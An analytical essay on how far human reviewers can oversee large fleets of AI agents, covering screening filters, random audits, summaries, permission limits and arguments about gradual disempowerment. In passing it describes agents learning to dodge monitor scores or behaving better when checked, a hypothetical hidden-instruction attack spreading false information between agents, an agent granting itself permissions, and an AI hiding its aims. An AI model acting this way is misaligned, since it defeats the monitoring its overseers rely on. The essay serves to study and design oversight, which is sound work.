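As an example of amplification, suppose one of those reviewers discovers that a supplier's invoices are forged. Rejecting the invoice on the screen deals with one case. A rule that blocks the supplier takes a few more seconds to write and deals with every later invoice from that supplier to any of the 200 agents. Telukunta and colleagues recommend switches that stop a whole group of agents at once. Amplification also spreads mistakes, so a reviewer who blocks the wrong supplier disrupts all 200 agents.

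Filtering is a form of attenuation that changes what the reviewers see but not how the agents behave. By Ashby's law, each disturbance still needs a suitable response, so if a filter hides a harmful action from the reviewers, something else has to deal with it. The same applies to harmful actions that samples and summaries leave out. Restricting what agents can do is also a form of attenuation, but it removes the disturbances themselves.

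### What can a weak filter find?

Suppose software gives every action a quick score and reviewers check only the highest-scoring ones. Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, proves a limit on how much this can help. The software screens K items, and people check B of them. A share p of the items is informative, which for an overseer can mean faulty. The quality of the screening, J, is the mutual information between an item's score and whether it is informative. On average, the checks find at most

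B × (p + 0.59 × √(JK/B))

informative items. The first term is what random checks would find, and the second is the most that screening can add.

The proof uses the data-processing inequality. The software selects a share α = B/K of the items using only their scores, so the selection can't contain more than J bits about which items are faulty. If a share h of the selected items is faulty, learning that an item was selected changes its chance of being faulty from p to h. This change is worth

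D = h log₂(h/p) + (1 − h) log₂((1 − h)/(1 − p))

bits. Since it applies to a share α of the items, αD can't exceed J. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that D is at least 2(h − p)²/ln 2. Putting this into αD ≤ J gives h − p ≤ √((ln 2/2) × J/α), and √(ln 2/2) is about 0.59.

The five reviewers can check 150 of the 12,000 actions an hour. If 1% of the actions are faulty, random checks find 1.5 of the 120 faults on average. If J is 0.001 bits, about 1% of the uncertainty about each action, the bound is 150 × (0.01 + 0.59 × √0.08), or about 26 faults. A filter with so little information about each action could apparently multiply the number of faults found by 17.

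That figure is too optimistic, because Pinsker's inequality is loose when faults are rare. Solving for h directly shows that at most 5.7% of the checked items would be faulty, or about nine finds. Many real filters would do worse. If the scores of faulty and harmless actions both follow bell curves, and faulty actions score 0.37 standard deviations higher on average, the filter also has a J of about 0.001.

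| How the reviewers' 150 actions are chosen | Faults found per hour, on average |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.5 |
| Highest scores, bell-shaped distribution | 3 to 4 |
| Best possible filter with J = 0.001 | About 9 |
| Upper bound from the formula | About 26 |
| Perfect filter | 120 |

The difference between four and nine comes from the upper tail of the scores. Reviewers check only the top 1.25%, so information that separates a middling score from a low one doesn't help them. The bell-shaped filter spreads its information over all 12,000 actions, while the best filter uses nearly all of its information to pick out the 150 that reviewers will check. It works like a test that reacts to one rare warning sign and otherwise reveals nothing.

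Lei You shows that the tail of the score distribution also determines how much screening more items helps. The benefit grows only with the square root of a logarithm of K/B when scores are bell-shaped, but as a power of K/B when they have a heavier tail, such as a Pareto distribution. A practical test is therefore to double the number of items screened and see whether the best few candidates get noticeably better.

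Having more items to screen helps a scientist looking for promising results, but for an overseer it usually means more faults. If the agents' activity grew tenfold and the reviewers still made 150 checks, they would find about five faults an hour with the bell-shaped filter instead of about four, while the number of faults would rise from 120 to 1,200.

The bound also assumes that the items don't adapt to the filter. Lei You analyses a non-adversarial setting and warns that in practice people can craft records whose surface features mimic the truth. AI agents could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it. If a company retrained its agents to get fewer flags, they might learn to avoid faults, but they might also learn to avoid whatever raises the score. J would then fall, and last month's measurement would no longer apply. If faulty actions ended up with lower scores than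 harmless ones, checking the top 150 would find fewer faults than checking at random.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that a filter can save expert time without lowering quality comes from breast cancer screening. In European programmes, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system sorted the scans first.

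The AI system gave every scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scans that scored 8 or more, they could also display marks around suspicious areas, after first reading the scan without them. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported interim results for the first 80,000 women, including how the detected cancers were distributed in the AI group:

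| AI risk score | Scans | Cancers detected | Radiologists per scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 1 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 1 |
| 10, except the highest-risk scans | 2,385 | 72 | 2 |
| Highest-risk scans | 490 | 136 | 2 |

These scores help reviewers because the detected cancers are concentrated among the highest-scoring scans. The 490 highest-risk scans were 1.2% of the total and contained 56% of the detected cancers. By comparison, the top 1.25% of actions in the bell-shaped example contained about 3% of the faults. The four risk groups provide about 0.023 bits of information per scan, 23 times as much as the filter in that example. This estimate is probably a little high, because radiologists who saw a high score may have looked harder and found more cancers.

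*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in the AI group over the whole trial, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. The AI group also had more detected cancers (338 against 262) and almost the same number of false alarms (772 against 765).

Detecting more cancers at screening is most useful if fewer appear later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the women over two years of follow-up. Screening caught 80.5% of all the cancers found in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group (82 cases against 93), but chance could easily explain that difference. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the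 lighter reading load led to many more missed cancers.

Sorting alone can't explain the better detection, since most scans in the AI group had one reader instead of two. The marks and the visible risk scores probably helped, but the trial tested the whole procedure, so it can't separate their effects. It also counted readings but didn't measure how long they took.

Several features of screening made this result possible, and few of them carry over to AI agents. Two radiologists were already reading every scan, so the hospital could remove one reading and still have a person look at each image. Keeping at least one reading per scan also meant that sorting could save at most about half the work. A workload that doubled every year would cancel the 44% saving in about ten months.

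The five reviewers' filter is much riskier, because nobody looks at the 99% of actions it holds back. The Swedish trial didn't test the equivalent, which would have been to leave the scans with scores of 1 to 7 unread. That would have cut the remaining readings in the interim results by about two-thirds, but missed the six cancers that radiologists found in those scans.

A tumour doesn't learn which shapes get a low score, either. Doctors also eventually find out whether they were right, from a biopsy or a cancer that appears later. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), developers trained and tested the AI system on more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. A company that deployed a new agent last month has no comparable record of the agent's faults, some of which may never be discovered.

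The radiologists also had the experience and authority to overrule the software. They were supposed to recall women with the highest-risk scans unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they recalled only 39% of these women. Lång and colleagues warn that people may rely on the system too much over time, and that hospitals would have to keep monitoring its performance.

The trial took place in one country with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, but studies elsewhere have found similar results. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, AI support raised detection from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 scans and reduced reading by about a third.

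### What can random audits establish?

Random checks don't depend on a score, so agents can't avoid them by learning what raises the score. If 300 random checks find no faults, Lijo's formula gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, however many actions the agents take. If 1% of actions were faulty, the chance of finding no faults in 300 checks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%.

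At 12,000 actions an hour, a fault rate just below 1% still allows almost 120 faults an hour. The result also depends on reviewers recognising the faults they examine. If they miss 30% of them, the same clean audit shows only that the rate is below about 1.4%. The result applies only to the agents as they were during the audit, so a new model or a changed permission requires a new audit.

Audits are well suited to testing a filter. The five reviewers have time for 30 more cases an hour than the software escalates. In ten hours, they could use that time to check 300 random actions that the software didn't escalate. These checks aren't urgent, so reviewers can do them when no escalated case is waiting. A check already under way would delay an escalated case by at most two minutes.

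Sampling can also catch faults that recur. Suppose reviewers use all 150 hourly checks for random audits, which cover 1.25% of actions. A fault that occurs 100 times has a 72% chance of appearing in the sample at least once. If it does, reviewers can look for its cause.

But when a single action can cause a catastrophe, random audits have only a 1.25% chance of catching it. Suppose one of the 480,000 actions each week would destroy a company's customer database. Random audits would include such an action about once every 80 weeks, often too late to stop it. Audits also couldn't show that the risk was low enough. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one action in a million is catastrophic, the team would need to check about three million actions and find none that were. At 150 an hour, that would take 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work.

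Companies can improve these odds by sampling dangerous kinds of action more heavily. If only 100 actions an hour could destroy data, the reviewers could check all of them and still have time for 50 others. This works only if someone has identified the dangerous kinds in advance and each dangerous action waits until a reviewer has checked it.

### What do summaries leave out?

A summary can save more reading time than any filter in these examples. A reviewer could read fifty 200-word summaries in the 42 minutes it takes to read one 10,000-word log. Whether the summary is good enough depends on what the reviewer has to control.

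Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extend Ashby's law to address this. They describe both a system and its environment at several scales. Roughly, the scale of a behaviour is the number of components that take part in it, as Allen, Stacey and Bar-Yam (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems*, define it. A complexity profile C(n) gives the amount of information at each scale n. The multi-scale law states that a system can match its environment only if

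C_system(n) ≥ C_environment(n) at every scale n.

"Match" means that each component of the system has a different response for each condition that requires one from it. As with Ashby's law, a match doesn't guarantee success.

Each of the 200 agents in the earlier fleet has four equally likely states (working properly or one of three faults). If the agents' states are independent, the fleet has 400 bits at scale 1 and none at larger scales. If all the agents are always in the same state, perhaps because they share a database, the fleet has 2 bits at every scale from 1 to 200. The total across scales is 400 in both cases. This illustrates a trade-off in Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's definition, where components that act together produce more large-scale behaviour but have less freedom to behave differently from one another.

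For the shared fault, a manager needs only a one-line summary and a control with four settings that applies to the whole fleet. The same manager can't handle independent faults, because they require 400 bits at scale 1 and the control provides only 2. 200 people who each look after one agent and never consult one another can handle independent faults but have no large-scale response. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam similarly note that a national government can't tailor schools to every town's needs, but that it would make little sense for each city to set its own policy on international trade.

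A coarse description is therefore enough for someone who makes only large-scale decisions, as long as others handle the details. But the law doesn't guarantee that the details will stay small. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam note that their formalism doesn't deal with causation, so it can't show whether a fault in one agent today will become a fault in all 200 tomorrow.

In the earlier example of a wrong price in a shared database, the number of wrong entries grows by a factor of 1.5 an hour. If the manager's report lists only problems that affect at least 1,000 records, the wrong price first appears in it after about 17 hours. At the start, correcting a single entry would have been enough. The report was accurate throughout, and its threshold may have been sensible for problems that don't spread.

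Physicists can sometimes work out which details to ignore. Allen and colleagues cite phase transitions, such as a liquid turning to gas, where a mathematical method identifies the few quantities that matter at large scales. They wanted to generalise this approach to other complex systems. Designers of summaries of AI agents' work have no such method and have to guess which small events might grow.

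One precaution is to report events by how much harm they could do, even if they have done little so far. The summary would then include an agent giving itself new permissions, even though this is only one action among thousands. Beer proposed a related safeguard, an alarm that goes straight to top management when something is badly wrong, bypassing the layers that might tone it down. He called it algedonic, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure.

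Attackers can also target summaries. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical attack in which a document contains hidden instructions for the agent that reads it. The agent then spreads false information to other agents, and the reports that reach human reviewers make the result look legitimate. The paper also recommends linking each escalated case to the full record of what happened, which helps if reviewers sometimes open the record. Checking a random sample of summaries against their logs would show how often the two disagree.

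### Narrowing what agents may do

If an agent has no permission to delete the customer database, software blocks every attempt without taking any of the reviewers' time. By comparison, in the example with one catastrophic action a week, a random audit has a 1.25% chance of including that action. The bell-shaped filter would send it to a reviewer about 3% of the time if it looked like other faulty actions.

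This works only if the restriction is outside the agent's control. Telukunta and colleagues recommend giving each agent credentials for only the tools it needs, and having separate software check them each time the agent uses a tool. That software would also enforce spending limits, since an agent might misread or ignore written instructions. An agent can't get around such limits by learning to get low risk scores. It would have to find a flaw in the software or another agent with wider permissions that will act for it.

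Narrower permissions can also reduce the number of cases that need review. Suppose 30 of the five reviewers' 120 cases an hour are requests to delete records. The company starts moving these records to an archive instead of permanently deleting them, and anyone can restore them within 30 days. Since mistakes are now easy to undo, the software no longer escalates these requests. The load falls to 90 cases an hour, utilisation falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the average wait falls from 1.1 minutes to 14 seconds.

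A clumsier restriction could instead overload the reviewers. If the company made agents ask a person before every deletion, however minor, and the 30 requests became 90, the reviewers would receive 180 cases an hour but could complete only 150. Removing the permission without offering an alternative would keep the queue short but leave some legitimate work undone.

Permissions allow or block whole kinds of action, so they are most useful when the agent doesn't need the harmful kind. An agent often doesn't need to delete a database, for example. But an agent that answers customers' emails needs permission to send email, and the same permission lets it send a defamatory reply as well as a helpful one. A person or a program has to read what the agent wrote to tell them apart.

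## Do these limits show that people will lose control of AI-run systems?

People who expect AI-run systems to slip out of human control often argue from the limits on oversight:

1. AI-run systems produce more and more situations that need distinct human responses.
2. People's capacity to respond is bounded.
3. Situations that nobody responds to go uncorrected.
4. Therefore, human control over outcomes declines.

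The models give good reason to think that people can't check everything AI systems do. Whether people also lose control depends on what the systems do when nobody checks them, which isn't part of the argument.

### How strong are the premises?

AI activity is growing, but most of it may not need a distinct human response. Ashby's law counts only disturbances that call for different responses, so a million more orders of a familiar kind may add no variety. Enough familiar cases can still overload people. Chin and colleagues give the example of a company that can easily answer one freedom-of-information request but may miss the legal deadline if 1,000 arrive at once. The first premise is therefore easier to defend if it concerns the number of cases instead of their variety. It also assumes that a person has to respond, although companies can often automate routine responses.

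The second premise is well supported for one person with a fixed set of tools. It's less clear how much one person's decisions can achieve, since a single rule can settle thousands of later cases. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. Nobody has a general figure for that number.

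The third premise is often false. Some errors fade on their own, and software blocks others, such as a second payment of the same invoice. The premise holds for errors that persist or spread and that no other part of the system catches.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the systems do things people wouldn't want when nobody responds. Suppose agents face 10,000 choices a day that people would like to make themselves, but people have time for only 1,000. The agents make the other 9,000. If they choose as people would have chosen 99.9% of the time, nine choices a day go wrong. If they do so 90% of the time, 900 go wrong, even though the shortage of human attention is the same.

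### Four possible futures

A thought experiment shows how much depends on the AI system's aims. It involves a system that always reports truthfully, recognises every potential problem and asks people whenever it is unsure what they would want. As the system grows, four things could happen to its questions.

| Future | What happens | What it assumes about the system's aims |
|---|---|---|
| People are overwhelmed | Questions multiply faster than people can answer them | The system wants people to stay in control but doesn't know their aims well enough to decide alone |
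| People are enhanced | Implants or other aids let people keep up with the questions | The same |
| The number of questions stays constant | The system grows, but the number of decisions that need people doesn't | The system knows which decisions matter to people and leaves those to them |
| A finite description is enough | People describe their aims once, and the system needs no further answers | The system adopts these aims and keeps to them in new circumstances |

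If people are overwhelmed, they lose control of the system even though it acts to help them keep control. Enhancement prevents this only if it continues as long as the growth does.

An AI-run system may be able to grow without sending people more questions, since large organisations already manage something similar. A minister's working day is no longer in a large department than in a small one, because officials settle most matters themselves. But a steady number of questions doesn't prove that people are making the decisions that matter. If a company limits its agents to 100 questions a day, people will receive only 100, even if 1,000 decisions needed their judgement.

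Whether people could describe their aims once and for all depends partly on how long the description must be. At 10 bits a second, one person could convey a million bits in about 28 hours, but 10¹⁵ bits would take more than three million years. In that case, the system would have to learn people's aims in some other way, such as from existing records of what they say and do, or by consulting detailed simulations of people.

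All four futures assume that the system is honest. A system that hid other aims might ask very few questions. People would then have a comfortable workload while losing control, and a queueing model would not show the problem.

### Steering what nobody can follow

People already control many organisations whose work they could never check in full, so control doesn't require checking every action. Shareholders don't read a company's invoices, and ministers don't read every letter their departments send. A voter who chooses among eight parties every four years provides at most 3 bits of information each time (log₂ 8 = 3), but elections can still change what an entire government does.

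Chin and colleagues compare this kind of control to a shepherd using a dog to move a flock without directing each sheep. Similarly, a delivery company leaves the driving to its drivers and pays a bonus for reaching a delivery target. Both arrangements work because the subordinates' aims are close enough to those of the person in charge, or because rewards and penalties bring them closer.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) summarises a result by the economist Dessein that delegation is efficient only when the subordinate's preferences are close enough to the superior's. It also describes Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative. For example, a company's board might have the right to reject any plan, but if an AI system chooses which plans the board sees, the system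 has much of the real authority.

Expert subordinates are harder to supervise, but governments have experience with them too. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, points out that government agencies know more about their fields than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that agencies may depart from their original goals. Administrative law responds with rules on what legislatures may delegate and what procedures agencies must follow. Caputo proposes learning from these rules when delegating to AI systems.

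The comparison may fail if AI systems become far more capable than the people in charge. According to *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), delegation to bodies such as central banks and constitutional courts works because legislatures or voters can monitor them, assess their performance and take their powers back. A far more capable AI system might understand its overseers much better than they understood it, which would undermine their monitoring. A legislature that distrusts a central bank can hire other economists, but if it distrusted such an AI system, the only expert it could consult might be another AI system with the same blind spots.

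### What if institutions no longer need people?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to doubt the comparison with owners and voters. It argues that people influence institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need human labour and thought to function. If AI systems replace that labour, people could keep their votes but lose much of what makes institutions serve them.

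A government needs people to pay taxes and to serve in its army and police, so it has reasons to keep them productive and reasonably content. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from resources such as oil, depends less on taxpayers. AI could have a similar effect. Suppose taxes on people's work provide 70% of a government's revenue. A strike by half of all workers would cut its revenue by 35%. If AI systems did most of the work and taxes on human work provided only 10%, the same strike would cut revenue by 5%. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, but a government that replaced them with machines would no longer need their consent.

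This could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions. One system might cut a company's costs by replacing staff, as its managers asked. Another might raise a government's revenue by favouring industries that employ almost nobody. Together, they would make ordinary people less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that such changes reinforce one another, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which then affect the economy. They warn that people's loss of influence could be effectively irreversible.

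The argument that people could lose their leverage doesn't depend on limits to human attention, because this could happen even if they had time to check every action. A review team could also be overloaded in a country where workers have plenty of leverage. But the two problems can make each other worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to become too fast and complex for people to oversee, which would make it harder for people to notice that they were losing influence in time to act.

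Every institution so far has needed people, so it is hard to test how much of institutions' good behaviour comes from that need. Pensioners are a partial counterexample to the idea that institutions treat people well only when they need their work. Most pensioners no longer work, but governments still pay them pensions, in part because they vote. However, they live in societies where other people work, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves.

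In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, such as meaningful opposition. Jedlička expects people to react in advance to what they think AI will do, much as depositors can ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money because they expect it to fail. People might organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use AI, and the conflict could change how AI develops.

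This is a good reason not to treat gradual disempowerment as inevitable. However, the opposition that Jedlička expects needs leverage too. Strikes work when employers need workers, so resistance is more likely to succeed early on. But it may come too late if AI at first makes most people richer and gives them little reason to object.

### Who loses control, and of what?

"Losing control" can refer to different events, so Chin and colleagues always ask who has lost control and at what level. If a delivery driver loses control of a truck, the company can often deliver the goods with another truck. If an earthquake stops most of its drivers, the company loses control of its deliveries. Control at a higher level may survive many failures at a lower one and then be lost after one more. The *Titanic*, for example, could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but it sank because five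 flooded.

In a company that runs AI agents, reviewers might lose control of individual payments while a spending limit still held. Managers might even lose control of spending while the owners could still replace the managers and shut the system down.

People can lose control without any AI system gaining it. Chin and colleagues describe an AI agent that deleted and rebuilt part of Amazon's cloud service in December 2025, leading to an outage of more than 13 hours. Customers lost control of their work, but the agent gained no power over it. Such failures can affect many organisations at once if they rely on the same suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses bought through programming interfaces in 2025.

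Control can also pass from some people to others. Voters limit what a government can do, but a government can use AI to monitor and restrict its citizens. Officials might then have more control than before, and most other people less. Calling this a decline in "human control" as a whole would be misleading.

### Checking, detecting and changing course

The limits on oversight could support three conclusions, from weakest to strongest: people can't check every action, can't detect systematic drift, or can't change course. Evidence that people can't check every action is often presented as if it proved that they can't change course.

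**People can't check every action.** The queueing, growth and fan-out models and the measurements of reading speed all bear directly on this conclusion. It already holds for the five reviewers, but it has also long been true of most large organisations, so it can't by itself show that people have lost control.

Reviewers can often detect systematic drift by checking a random sample of actions. Sampling theory matters more for this problem than queueing theory, and its results are more encouraging. Suppose the share of bad actions doubles from 1% to 2%. If reviewers check 1,200 random actions and raise the alarm when at least 19 are bad, they will notice the change almost nine times in ten, with about a 4% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. With no other cases to review, the five reviewers could do this in eight hours, however many actions the agents took.

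Sampling fails if reviewers can't recognise a bad action, if agents behave better when someone is checking, or if people stop checking a reliable system, as the rational-inattention models predict. The data-processing inequality also limits what supervisors can learn from reports. None of these problems follows from the volume of AI activity alone.

Even a perfect audit of individual actions could miss the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because each action might be exactly what someone asked for. Detecting it would require society-wide measurements, such as the share of a government's revenue that depends on people's work. The multi-scale version of Ashby's law makes the same distinction between small-scale and large-scale behaviour.

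**People can't change course.** An order to stop contains very little information, so reading speed rarely prevents people from giving it. The models of delay are more relevant, because an order can arrive after an error has grown too large to correct. Suppose a loss of £1 million doubles every month, and people can remove at most £100 million a month. If nobody intervenes, the loss passes £100 million after about 6.6 months, and from then on it keeps growing whatever they do.

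People must also be able to manage without the system they want to stop. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. The quality of service later fell, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna began hiring people again. It could do this because there were still people who could do the job, but there may not be if people stop practising. Chin and colleagues also cite trials in which participants who lost their AI assistant partway through then solved 57% of fraction problems in a test, compared with 73% for people who had never had one. Those trials measured a short-term effect, so they don't show that whole professions will lose their skills.

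Finally, people must want to change course, and AI can also influence whether they do. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on its algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. None of the capacity models covers this, because they all take the overseer's goals as given.

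In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) consider people permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and have no realistic way to restore it. Delegation alone doesn't meet this standard, because people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement.

Nor is it enough to show that AI is improving faster than oversight. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between capability and control as

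G = C_AI − C_control.

Suppose capability rises from 50 to 90 on some common scale while control rises from 100 to 110. The gap, measured as capability minus control, rises from −50 to −20, but control is still greater than capability. As with review capacity, control would fall behind only if the trend lasted long enough. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that no agreed scale exists for either quantity.

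### Too little oversight or unreliable systems?

Some critics reject the idea that the problem is one of human capacity. *AI Oversight, Liability Laundering, and the Risk Managers*, an opinion piece on the European Commission's Futurium platform, argues that companies deploy unstable systems and then call the resulting failures a problem of scaling oversight. It says these companies buy automated oversight built on the same kinds of models, then cite it as evidence of responsible deployment when they expand further. The piece compares this to the credit ratings that failed before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that needed ratings paid for them.

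It also argues that human review often protects the company more than the public. Its example is a radiologist who signs off on 1,000 AI readings in one shift, which leaves about 29 seconds for each if the shift lasts eight hours. The signature makes the radiologist legally responsible but doesn't show that anyone exercised judgement.

Review can be a formality even when reviewers have plenty of time. In May 2026, Starbucks Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. According to the company's internal investigation, staff had used generative AI to write the slogan. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process. Some signed without opening the attachments, and someone added the slogan later without sending it for approval, so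 doubling the number of reviewers would probably not have helped.

One failure doesn't prove that human review can't work, so the opinion piece overstates its case when it treats the invented legal citations that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in court as conclusive proof. In the Swedish mammography trial, people and AI clearly worked well together. But the piece is right that capacity is only half of the calculation. Four hundred agents would give the five reviewers a utilisation of 1.6. The company could bring it back to 0.8 by doubling the number of reviewers, making the agents reliable enough to halve the number of cases that need review, or not deploying the additional 200 agents.

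According to the piece, more reliable models are the only lasting solution. They would reduce the load, but a company can only find out whether its models are reliable if it has people or tools that can recognise the models' mistakes.
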